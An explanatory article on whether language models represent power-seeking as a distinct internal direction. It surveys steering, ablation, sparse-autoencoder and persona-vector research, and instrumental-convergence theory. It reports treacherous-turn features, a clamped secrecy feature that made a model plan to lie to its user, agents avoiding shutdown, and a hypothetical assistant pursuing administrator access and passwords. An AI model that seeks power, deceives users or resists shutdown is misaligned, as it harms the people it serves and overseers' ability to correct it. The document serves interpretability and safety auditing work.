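# Whether power-seeking exists as a distinct internal representation in language models

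## Power-seeking, and what it would mean for a model to represent it

In AI safety research, power-seeking is a tendency to choose actions that gain or keep power. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce language, compute long lists of numbers as they run, and researchers can record and alter these numbers. They have found patterns in the numbers that track power, and strengthening or weakening some of these patterns changes the model's behavior. Researchers have not settled whether such patterns represent power-seeking itself or part of a broader trait. Power-seeking could also be a by-product of general planning that no single pattern captures.

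Whether power-seeking has a distinct internal representation matters most to someone who has trained a model to stop seeking power and wants to confirm that the training worked. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects training to select strongly against any power-seeking that the trainers can observe. Such training could remove the tendency, or leave one that shows only in situations nobody tested, and behavioral tests would give the same results in both cases. Measurements inside the model might distinguish the two, but only if the model represents power-seeking internally and the researcher has found the right representation.

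### Power, and the tendency to seek it

Power here means the ability to influence the world. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on decision-making agents, defines it more precisely as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more of that ability. Money counts as power on this definition because it serves many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are out of reach. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Experiments on language models need concrete examples that people have labelled. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used a dataset of scenarios that people had ranked by degree of power and sorted into categories such as coercive, expert, economic, political and military power.

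These definitions agree on easy cases but can disagree on hard ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its final goals. For example, whether a seat on a regulator's board or a large sum of money confers more power depends on what the holder is trying to do. So an experimenter who labels one action as the power-seeking one has probably made some judgement about goals.

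Power-seeking is also narrower than bad behaviour. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain or keep control of anything. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

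A model can understand power without seeking it. Suppose a historian asks a model why a coup succeeded, and the model correctly answers that the plotters held the barracks and the radio station while the president was abroad. That answer requires a concept of power, which is whatever the model uses to judge how much power someone has in a described situation. Suppose the same model declines to take part in a coup, and declines every similar offer, even when it has the means to accept. It has the concept of power but lacks the power-seeking propensity, which is a tendency to seek power in its own choices. An internal pattern that becomes active on text about coups is evidence for the concept, but whether it is also evidence for the propensity is a separate question. Conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of a model from the AI company Anthropic,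 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found internal features related to power-seeking and similarly warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

The distinction affects how researchers collect their data. To capture a concept, Zou and colleagues show the model a scenario, ask it to consider the amount of power in it, and record the model's activations just before it states the amount. To capture a function, their term for a process the model carries out, they run the same instruction with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and with a reference prompt that does not, then compare the activations across the model's replies. They report that the function method was better at tracking a model's inclination to pursue power. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the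 field, also classes power-seeking as a function and morality as a concept. The function method comes closer to measuring the propensity, but because its prompts request the behaviour, the resulting pattern may reflect obedience to that request rather than a tendency to seek power unasked.

### Reading, steering and ablating a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). This vector, written h, has thousands of entries in current models. A direction is a fixed vector v, in the same space as h, that researchers take to represent a concept or trait. Throughout this section, v has length 1.

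The most common way to find a direction is to subtract averages. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues collect activations at the last token of each text in two contrasting datasets, average each set, and take the difference. Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis instead. They pair the examples, subtract the activations within each pair, and keep the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. Since finding a direction takes so little data, the fact that someone has found one is weak evidence about how the model represents a concept. *PERSONA* (2026) computes directions for personality traits using an automated pipeline that takes an English description of a trait and writes the contrasting prompts. The procedure does not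 test whether the model represents that trait as a distinct category.

With a direction in hand, there are three basic operations:

- Reading computes v·h, the dot product of the two vectors, which measures how far the activations point along v. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that turns a number like this into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold.
- Steering replaces h with h + αv and lets the model carry on from there. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. As *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets it out, α can differ by layer and by token, and the model's own parameters stay as they were.
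- Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) over replies in which a model tries to gain control and (1, 1) over replies in which it does not. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new text produces h = (2, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), which raises the reading by α to 5. Ablating the original h instead gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the reading to 0.

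Suppose another direction, u = (1, 0), represents cruelty. Its reading is 2 at first, 3.8 after the steering and 0.8 after the ablation. The reading changes because the two directions overlap: v·u = 0.6, so each unit of steering along v adds 0.6 along u. If cruelty caused the model's attempts to gain control, steering along v would still produce more of them, and ablating v would still produce fewer. An experimenter who looked only at v would conclude that v was the power-seeking direction, and would miss the only evidence against this, the cruelty reading of 0.8 that remains after the ablation.

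Unlike subtracting averages, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to name a trait in advance. It is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a very large set, under a penalty that keeps nearly all the weights at zero for any given token. This can be written as h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where h is the model's activation vector, each d is a learned direction, each f is its strength on the current token (zero or positive), and b is a constant. Each direction is called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and researchers work out afterwards what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. The rebuilt activations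 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore lie outside every feature, and a search of the features for power-seeking would miss anything represented only there.

All these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze and colleagues separate a weak form (some features are linear) from a strong form (all of them are) and find much more support for the weak one, so power-seeking could be a nonlinear feature. Under the related superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so overlaps like the one between v and u above are normal. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation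 hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a formal version with two definitions, one tied to probing and the other to steering. "The model represents power-seeking linearly" can therefore mean that a probe can detect it or that adding a vector can change it, and showing one does not establish the other.

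### Three views

According to the separate-representation view, power-seeking has its own internal representation that researchers can locate. A good enough direction in the model's activations would track its propensity to seek power, and researchers could use that direction to change the propensity while leaving most else about the model unchanged.

On the shared-trait view, researchers can locate a broader trait or a persona (a character that prompting, steering or training can get the model to play), of which power-seeking is only one part. If so, ruthlessness, deceit and a desire for control would tend to increase and decrease together.

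On the planning view, power-seeking results from goals plus general planning and has no feature of its own. This view rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals make the same means useful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain and gathers resources simply because doing so is effective for that job, without needing to "want" power.

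All of these views are compatible with language models having a concept of power. The planning view more or less requires it, since a planner has to be able to tell which actions bring control in order to choose them for that reason. Finding a direction that cleanly and accurately represents the concept therefore would not settle the dispute. The answer may also differ between models. Training could give one model a separate representation of power-seeking and leave another to work out each time that power is useful.

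### Five tests for a distinct representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the printing works. People use only the street information to find their way, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

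Yetman restricts this account to states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs or maps, and excludes states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. The concept of power is the first kind of state. If a model has an internal state for a power-seeking propensity, that state looks more like the second kind, so the conditions need some adapting. The conditions also don't test for distinctness, since a single state could satisfy all four for both power-seeking and cruelty. The tests below draw on Yetman and on the experimental scheme of Zou and colleagues, and add criteria for distinctness.

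1. It can be read off. On texts that played no part in finding the direction, v·h should be higher when the model is about to choose power than when it is about to choose something else. *DISCO* (2025) plots activations from the model Llama 3.1 8B for sentences with and without power-seeking behaviour, in the parts of the model where a straight line best separates the two groups. A plot like that is a start, but a model with only the concept of power could produce it too. There is also a worry that nothing in the model uses the information. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several sciences, argues that information that one could decode from a brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

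2. It is separate from related traits. The direction should respond to power-seeking without cruelty and stay quiet for cruelty without power-seeking. This is hard to arrange, because the two so often occur together in the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem: even if a model does represent the target concept linearly, a direction that researchers recover from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside it in the data.

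3. Changing it changes choices. Steering up should make the model take power more often when it has alternatives, and steering down should make it do so less often. What counts is the action. Bigelow and colleagues steer models towards personas that include Machiavellianism, and they measure the result by asking whether a given statement is something the model would say, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. That measures how a model describes itself. A benchmark such as MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based choice games whose scenes carry labels for power and harm, comes closer to measuring what it does.

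4. It works across settings. A direction that comes from short questions should also read and steer correctly in a long game, or in an office task where the model has real tools, and so on. This is Yetman's requirement of robustness, carried over to choices. Zou and colleagues tried something of the sort with honesty. They found a direction by telling a model to be honest or dishonest, and it sorted held-out examples of the same type with over 90% accuracy. They then looked at scenarios in which nobody told the model to lie but it had an incentive to, and saw a visible contrast between an honest reply and a dishonest one. The move from instruction to incentive is the right kind of move, though a contrast between a couple of scenarios is thin evidence.

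5. Nothing that drives the behaviour remains once it is gone. After ablation the tendency should disappear, where in the two-dimensional example it would only have shrunk. Zou and colleagues call this kind of experiment termination and pair it with recovery, in which the experimenter removes the concept completely, puts the one direction back and sees whether the behaviour returns. Termination speaks to whether the direction is necessary, recovery to whether it is sufficient. This is the hardest test to pass with any confidence, because a model that no longer seeks power in the experimenter's scenarios may do so in others. It is also the one that the person checking a trained model cares about most.

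A direction may well pass some of these tests and fail others, as Zou and colleagues showed for utility, the concept of how good a situation is for the people in it. Using LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of scenarios, one better than the other, they found directions by several methods and ran three experiments on each. First, they checked how well the direction picked the better scenario. Second, they cut off 250 scenarios midway, had the model continue them while steering toward higher or lower utility, and scored the continuations with a separate program that rates sentiment. Third, they ablated the direction and measured how much accuracy fell.

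The direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, was the most accurate, but steering with it changed the model's output little or not at all. Another direction, called prompt difference, was accurate and steered the output well, yet ablating it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the model presumably had the same information elsewhere. The difference of averages did best across the three experiments overall. The steering result is limited evidence because a sentiment score is a rough stand-in for utility. Utility in this experiment is also a concept, in the same category as the ability to analyse a coup. Even so, different extraction methods applied to the same model and data gave directions that differed considerably in their accuracy and in the effects of steering and ablation.

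The pattern of passes and failures can be evidence about the three views. The shared-trait view predicts a direction that reads and steers well but is also tied to deceit and cruelty, though badly chosen examples would produce the same result. If a model keeps choosing power after ablation in situations where power helps with its task, that favours the planning view, unless the experimenter ablated the wrong direction. The separate-representation view requires the most evidence, because one direction must pass all five tests in the same model.

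## The case that power-seeking has a representation of its own

The case for a separate representation starts with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of human text, much of it about people who want power. Suppose a duke in a novel covets the throne, and the king falls ill. A reader who remembers the duke's ambition expects him to visit the captain of the guard rather than the physician. A model that keeps track of the ambition will predict the next page better, and recording it once in a form the model can reuse probably takes less computation than working it out again at every token. The same kind of record would also help the model predict a boardroom drama or a history of Rome.

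So far, this argument gives the model only a concept of power-seeking in other people. The argument for a propensity relies on the model also writing text. When it continues the duke's dialogue, its representation of his ambition has to shape his words. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, a theory that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training (all the training that follows) brings out one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. If that theory is right, the Assistant has some level of ambition just as the duke does, and one direction could represent ambition in both. Post-training might lower the Assistant's level without deleting the direction.

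A model might be expected to represent ambition separately from villainy because human text describes many people who have only one of these traits. Some founders of charities fight for control of their boards, and plenty of bullies have no interest in running anything. A model with a single direction for ambition and cruelty would predict these people badly. The strength of this argument depends on how often text separates the two traits, which is hard to estimate, so a model could still represent ambition as an inseparable part of villainy.

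### What the view predicts

If a model represents power-seeking as a distinct direction v in its activations, the dot product of v with an activation h should be high just before the model takes control of something for itself, even when the text never mentions power and nobody has asked the model to be ambitious. It should be lower when the model explains someone else's coup.

The separate-representation view allows v to overlap with the directions for cruelty and deceit, but the part left after removing that overlap should still affect power-seeking. In the earlier two-dimensional example, v was (0.6, 0.8) and the cruelty direction u was (1, 0). Subtracting the part of v that lies along u leaves (0, 0.8). On the separate-representation view, steering along this remainder should still make the model choose power more often, without changing its cruelty reading. On the shared-trait view,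 it should have very little effect.

In any setting, steering along v should also change how the model chooses between actions that bring different amounts of power but are equally kind and equally useful for the task. Ablating v should stop the model from taking power that nobody told it to take, without making it worse at planning tasks such as running a supply chain or playing chess. This is the biggest difference from the planning view, which implies that stopping power-seeking everywhere would require damaging the model's planning or changing its goals.

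### Power-seeking features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence for the view comes from the sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. There were too many features to inspect one by one, so the researchers searched with targeted prompts. They kept features that were active on every prompt in a relevant set, and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Their appendix lists seven features under the heading "Power-seeking behavior", with short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote:

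- harm and abuse, including credit-card theft
- traps or surprise attacks
- villainous plots to take over the world
- political revolution
- betrayal and double-crossing
- expressions of desire to seize power
- world domination and the desire for supreme control

The researchers chose the heading, so it is not evidence that the model groups these features together. Wanting to seize power has a different feature from betrayal or abuse, which gives the separate-representation view some support. But it also has a different feature from world domination and from revolution, which looks more like a set of topics than a single trait. The first five features come from the autoencoder with about 1 million features and the last two from the one with about 34 million, so the autoencoder's size may partly determine how finely the list divides the subject.

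Two other features are relevant. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when a system that behaved well while it was weak turns on people once it is strong enough to do so. The feature that the researchers labelled "treacherous turns" was active on a complaint about companies that change the terms once an acquisition is complete, on another about an online platform that introduced advertisements after it became dominant, and on a remark that prosecutors need not keep their word after a defendant has admitted the charges. A feature for biding time and hiding strength was active on text about a man who kept quiet for nearly ten years and about an army too weak to take something back. None of the displayed examples for either feature involves an AI system, so the features seem to represent an abstract pattern, as we would expect from the argument from pretraining. However, the examples show the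 model reading about other people's plans, and the researchers trained the autoencoders on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

Templeton and colleagues test whether features affect behaviour by clamping them, which means fixing a feature at some multiple of its highest observed value, usually between −10 and 10, while the model runs. They report that the features for deception and power-seeking induce matching behaviour, and their example is a feature for secrecy. When they clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. Secrecy often accompanies a bid for power but is distinct from it, so the example doesn't show what the features for seizing power would do. Clamping also pushes the model well outside its normal range. Discussing features for hatred, the researchers compare it to forcing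 the model to do something that training has taught it to resist. The results are therefore evidence of what the model can do, but only weak evidence of what it tends to do.

The researchers say that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They would expect pretraining to produce them, since the training data includes many stories of betrayal and killer robots, and they think it more interesting to ask when the features activate. Even activation can be ambiguous evidence: features for destructive AI became active when the researchers asked Claude about itself, but this might happen simply because a model is explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

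### Persona vectors

Persona vectors start from a named character trait, unlike sparse-autoencoder features. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The numbers here are from the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe in detail.

1. Researchers write instructions that call for the trait and others that suppress it. Five phrasings of the instruction and 20 questions give 100 replies for each persona.
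2. The model answers. When someone asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a model playing the evil persona advises keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.
3. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait, and again for coherence. The researchers discard replies that score too low on either.
4. For each remaining reply, they average the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens of the reply.
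5. They subtract the mean for the suppressing instructions from the mean for the eliciting ones, so v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.
6. They steer with v while the model answers 20 new, neutral questions ten times each, and the judge scores the results.

The activations come from the model's own replies while it plays the role, so this direction is closer to a measure of the model's propensity than one derived from texts other people wrote. But the model is still following an instruction, as it is in the function method in *Representation Engineering*.

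Later papers take the traits of evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination from the original work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for example, reuses sycophancy and hallucination, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues study evil and sycophancy along with impoliteness and humour. None of these traits is power-seeking. Evil is the closest, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, and manipulation is one way to get power. They also sorted the evil replies into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, including instrumental evil, which is harm as a means to something else. A vector for evil may therefore contain some power-seeking, mixed with cruelty for its own sake.

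The origin of these vectors supports the argument from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of pretraining) of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Nobody had trained the model to represent these traits, and they conclude that the vectors are useful for predicting text. Results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that the early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

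Other results from the same experiments give this view less support. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones (about 73 degrees apart), yet both steered the model toward the same trait. A vector can therefore steer a model toward a trait without being the only direction that does. The vectors for evil and impoliteness also changed in parallel during training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the representations of the two traits may be intertwined. If a model does not clearly separate harming people from being rude to them, it may not separate harming people from wanting power over them either.

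Steering also changed some replies a great deal and others hardly at all. In a comparison of ways to extract the evil vector, replies to prompts that described a character scored an average of 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering. Steering with a vector extracted from the same kind of prompt raised the average by 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5.

Other researchers have built vectors for power-seeking itself from similar contrasts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a behaviour called "power-seeking-inclination". One instruction tells the model to respond as someone who seeks as much power and influence as possible, believing this necessary for meaningful objectives. The opposite instruction describes someone who values humility, collaboration and limited authority and thinks too much power corrupts. The difference between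 the two gives a direction that could represent arrogance or a dislike of teamwork as easily as power-seeking. The first instruction also includes the reason the planning view would give for seeking power, that it is a means to other ends.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also steers power-seeking and has a judge model score the answers from 0 to 10. A high score means a strong inclination to seek or accept authority, whether or not the motive is altruistic. This sensibly separates power-seeking from malice, since a model that agrees to chair a hospital board to help the patients should score high and one that insults the patients should not. However, the judge still scores answers rather than choices in a game.

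Safety training can also make it harder to extract a vector for power-seeking. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the persona-vector recipe to 240 traits. For each trait, it uses five pairs of instructions and 240 questions to generate 2,400 replies, then filters out those that do not express the trait as instructed. If fewer than five replies survive on either side, it uses the unfiltered set instead. This happened only for evil, probably because the model mostly refused to act evil. If so, the vector for evil drew partly on replies that were not evil. The same could happen with power-seeking in a model trained not to seek power, which is the model an auditor would want to examine.

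### How much extraction proves

A more general objection is that these methods work for almost anything. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can be applied to any concept for which someone can label examples, and as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. At each layer, the method trains a nonlinear classifier f to recognise the concept from the model's activations. To find which small changes to the activations would most affect the classifier's output, it computes the gradient ∇f for each example, averages the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ, and takes the top eigenvectors as directions for the concept. Adding these directions at each layer steers the model.

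This method has steered models toward Shakespearean English, particular programming languages, science subjects, and higher or lower ratings in product reviews. A direction for Shakespearean English shows that a model can recognise and produce it, but does not show that the model is inclined to talk that way, and the same applies to a direction for power-seeking.

Finding such a direction should count for little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the method finds a working direction 95% of the time when a trait has its own representation, and 90% of the time when it does not, because some mixture of other representations also works. Finding a direction then multiplies the odds of a separate representation by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started with even odds should now put the probability at about 51%.

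A single direction can steer a model even when it is a mixture of directions for other concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues added a direction for dishonesty to one for Shakespearean English, and the sum, itself a single direction, steered the model to produce dishonest Shakespearean English. The model presumably has no separate representation of that combination. A direction for power-seeking could likewise be the sum of directions for assertiveness, confidence and disregard for rules.

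*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) shows how misleading a vector's name can be. It describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy. The vectors pointed in different directions, but all five had the same effect, which was to shift the model's readiness to act independently instead of deferring to the user. A vector labelled "power-seeking" might raise the same general readiness to act without asking. One probe in the same experiments accounted for about 80% of the variation in the behaviour it predicted (R² = 0.795), but changing the activations along its direction had no effect on that behaviour.

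There may also be fewer independent traits than there are names for them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 275 roles in three models. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance among the role directions. The largest component measured roughly how far a role was from the default Assistant. A few dimensions also captured most of the variation among directions for 240 traits. This favours the shared-trait view, though not decisively. The remaining 30% of the variance among roles could include a narrow trait with its own direction, which an analysis of the largest differences among hundreds of roles would tend to miss.

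Defenders of a separate representation can reply that extraction sometimes fails, so success is some evidence for one. Beaglehole and colleagues report that earlier contrastive methods could not steer some of the concepts they tested. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which clamping a feature had worked and built a steering vector for each from a few contrasting texts. Only two of the vectors worked as well as the features, and those for secrecy and self-improving AI did not work at all.

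The objection also has less force against sparse autoencoders, because researchers don't specify which traits an autoencoder should find. But the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million features, not counting the 65% of its features that stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. With that many features, it would be surprising if researchers searching specifically for power-seeking had found nothing.

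### One direction or several

Refusal is a better precedent for the separate-representation view than Shakespearean English, because refusing is something a model does and not just a subject it knows about. Arditi and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction controls whether a chat model declines harmful requests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues summarise the result in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), writing that the direction was both sufficient and necessary for refusal. If power-seeking were like this, it could pass the two hardest of the five tests.

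Later work has found more than one relevant direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and every direction in these cones controls refusal. A cone is the set of directions formed by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones for things such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

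*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal. Their directions typically have cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs are nearly perpendicular. Steering along any of them still has much the same effect, because the different kinds share a core of features, which were identified with a sparse autoencoder. Each kind adds a few features that affect the style of the refusal. Power-seeking could have a similar structure, with a common core and separate features for money, office and military force.

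The defender can accept all this and reply that a small subspace can still be located. The researcher looks for k directions at right angles to one another, v₁ to v_k, instead of a single direction v, and computes k numbers, v₁·h to v_k·h. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a five-dimensional subspace is still very specific. All five tests apply to it as they do to a single direction.

The reply works only if k stays small, because a large enough subspace contains all of activation space and therefore every behaviour. Wang and colleagues make the claim precise by defining the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that control it reliably. Control should improve as the researcher adds dimensions up to that number and then level off, while the quality of the model's output stays the same.

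They applied this definition to two kinds of refusal in two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one dimension was enough, and several quite different directions worked about equally well. When the models refused ordinary questions because they had been instructed to refuse everything, five dimensions were not enough in either model. The attempt also made Qwen's replies noticeably less coherent, perhaps because the subspace overlapped with more general abilities.

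Both kinds of refusal produce nearly the same sentences, but a subspace for the first had little effect on the second. Power-seeking may divide in the same way. A model might take control because someone has told it to play a tyrant, or because control would help it finish a task. The vectors described above come from instructions to play a part, so they may have little effect on the second kind. Power-seeking is also more varied than refusal, since a model could hoard money, lobby a regulator or copy itself to another server. If five dimensions cannot control refusal, there is no strong reason to expect a small subspace for power-seeking, though one is possible.

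## The case that power-seeking follows from planning alone

A model might take control of a budget because the budget would help it finish a task. To do that, it needs a goal, some knowledge of what its actions lead to, and a way of picking the action with the best result. It does not obviously need an internal state that represents wanting control. If planning alone explains the behavior, the activations may contain no power-seeking direction for researchers to find.

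### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things as means to those goals. Nick Bostrom later gave the argument its usual form, which *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) splits into two theses. The first, orthogonality, is that an intelligent agent could have any goal, including making paperclips. The second, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful means to a wide range of goals. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources, and Carlsmith and others add power.

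The standard illustration, from Marvin Minsky, is an agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The agent might turn the whole planet into computing hardware, even though its goal doesn't mention the planet.

Bostrom wants to predict what an agent with unknown goals would do, so he needs power to be useful for most goals. The planning view requires only that planning be enough to make a model seek power when power is useful for that model's own goal.

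### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to an outcome A, where the agent stays. The right door leads to a landing, from which the agent can go on to outcome B or outcome C. Only the final outcome matters to the agent, and v(A), v(B) and v(C) are the values its goal gives to the three outcomes. An agent that plans ahead compares two numbers and picks the door with the larger one:

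- left: v(A)
- right: the larger of v(B) and v(C)

If v(A) = 0.6, v(B) = 0.2 and v(C) = 0.7, the right door is worth 0.7 and the agent goes right. If v(C) were 0.5 instead, the agent would go left and lose no value by giving up the extra option.

Suppose we don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the three values independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, and two of the three are behind the right door, so the right door is best with probability 2/3. With n outcomes behind it, the probability is n/(n+1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

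The agent's calculation has no term for power, and the agent does not count its options or value them for their own sake. Someone who watched many such agents, each with a different goal, would see most of them choose the door with more options behind it and might conclude that they liked having options. Such an agent would not need a concept of power, although a language model will have learned one from its training text.

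The result depends on the agent looking ahead. If the agent considered only the next state, and the landing had its own value drawn from the same distribution, it would be equally likely to choose either door.

### From the example to a theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this reasoning into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They measure the power of a state s by averaging over many possible goals, each written as a reward function R that gives every state a number:

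POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2 and the landing has a power of 2/3. (This 2/3 matches the earlier probability only because the distribution is uniform.)

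POWER averages the landing's value over goals that the agent does not have. A researcher needs this average to describe the landing as powerful, but an agent with one goal only needs the landing's value for that goal. If a network works like the agent in the example, POWER is part of the researcher's description of the network and may not correspond to anything in its activations.

The theorems do not rely on independent random draws. Any three different values, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. The left door is best in two of these assignments and the right door in four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which is what "tend to" means in the paper's title. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under some conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function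 favour the first action as favour the second.

Shutdown is the most important application. An agent that has been switched off cannot reach any other state, so most reward functions favour staying on, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. The same holds in Pac-Man if one keeps the rules but discards the score. A player who runs into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most do not resemble the original score.

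Some power-seeking in this technical sense is harmless. The same mathematics suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour in complicated settings is rarely optimal. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Still, the example with two doors shows the important point for the planning view, which is that an agent can regularly choose power without representing it.

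### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett made a similar point about computer programs in "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978). He recalls the designer of a chess program complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents who relied on it could expect to harry the queen. But Dennett reports that none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

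*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways a chess program could come to move its queen too early without a rule that favours doing so. In one, the program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and considers the queen only if none of those moves scores well. Its scoring rewards aggression, but aggressive moves are hard to make in the opening, so moves by the lesser pieces score badly and the program moves its queen too early.

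In another case, the tendency depends on the opponent. The program uses weak tactics to control the centre of the board, and good players respond in ways that leave the program's queen as the only piece that can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to telling a driver to take two lefts and a right. The directions lead to a particular house only because of how the streets run, so nobody could work out the address from the directions alone.

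Cummins sets aside another case as boring, in which the program has a general rule to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game this is usually the queen, so the program constructs the goal of deploying the queen while running, although nobody wrote that goal into it.

All of these have plausible counterparts in a language model that works as an office assistant. The model might try solutions within its existing permissions first and look for wider permissions only when those solutions score badly, which would happen often on hard tasks. Or the office might be organised so that only administrators can get anything done, in which case a model with no unusual tendencies would keep asking for administrator access, though it might never ask in a different office. Or a general rule to remove whatever blocks the task might lead the model to form a temporary goal of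 getting the administrator's password.

The case that Cummins finds boring matters a lot to someone reading activations, because a probe could detect a temporary goal. But the goal would be about a password in this task and perhaps about a budget or a colleague's vote in the next, and these goals might not share a direction in the model's activations.

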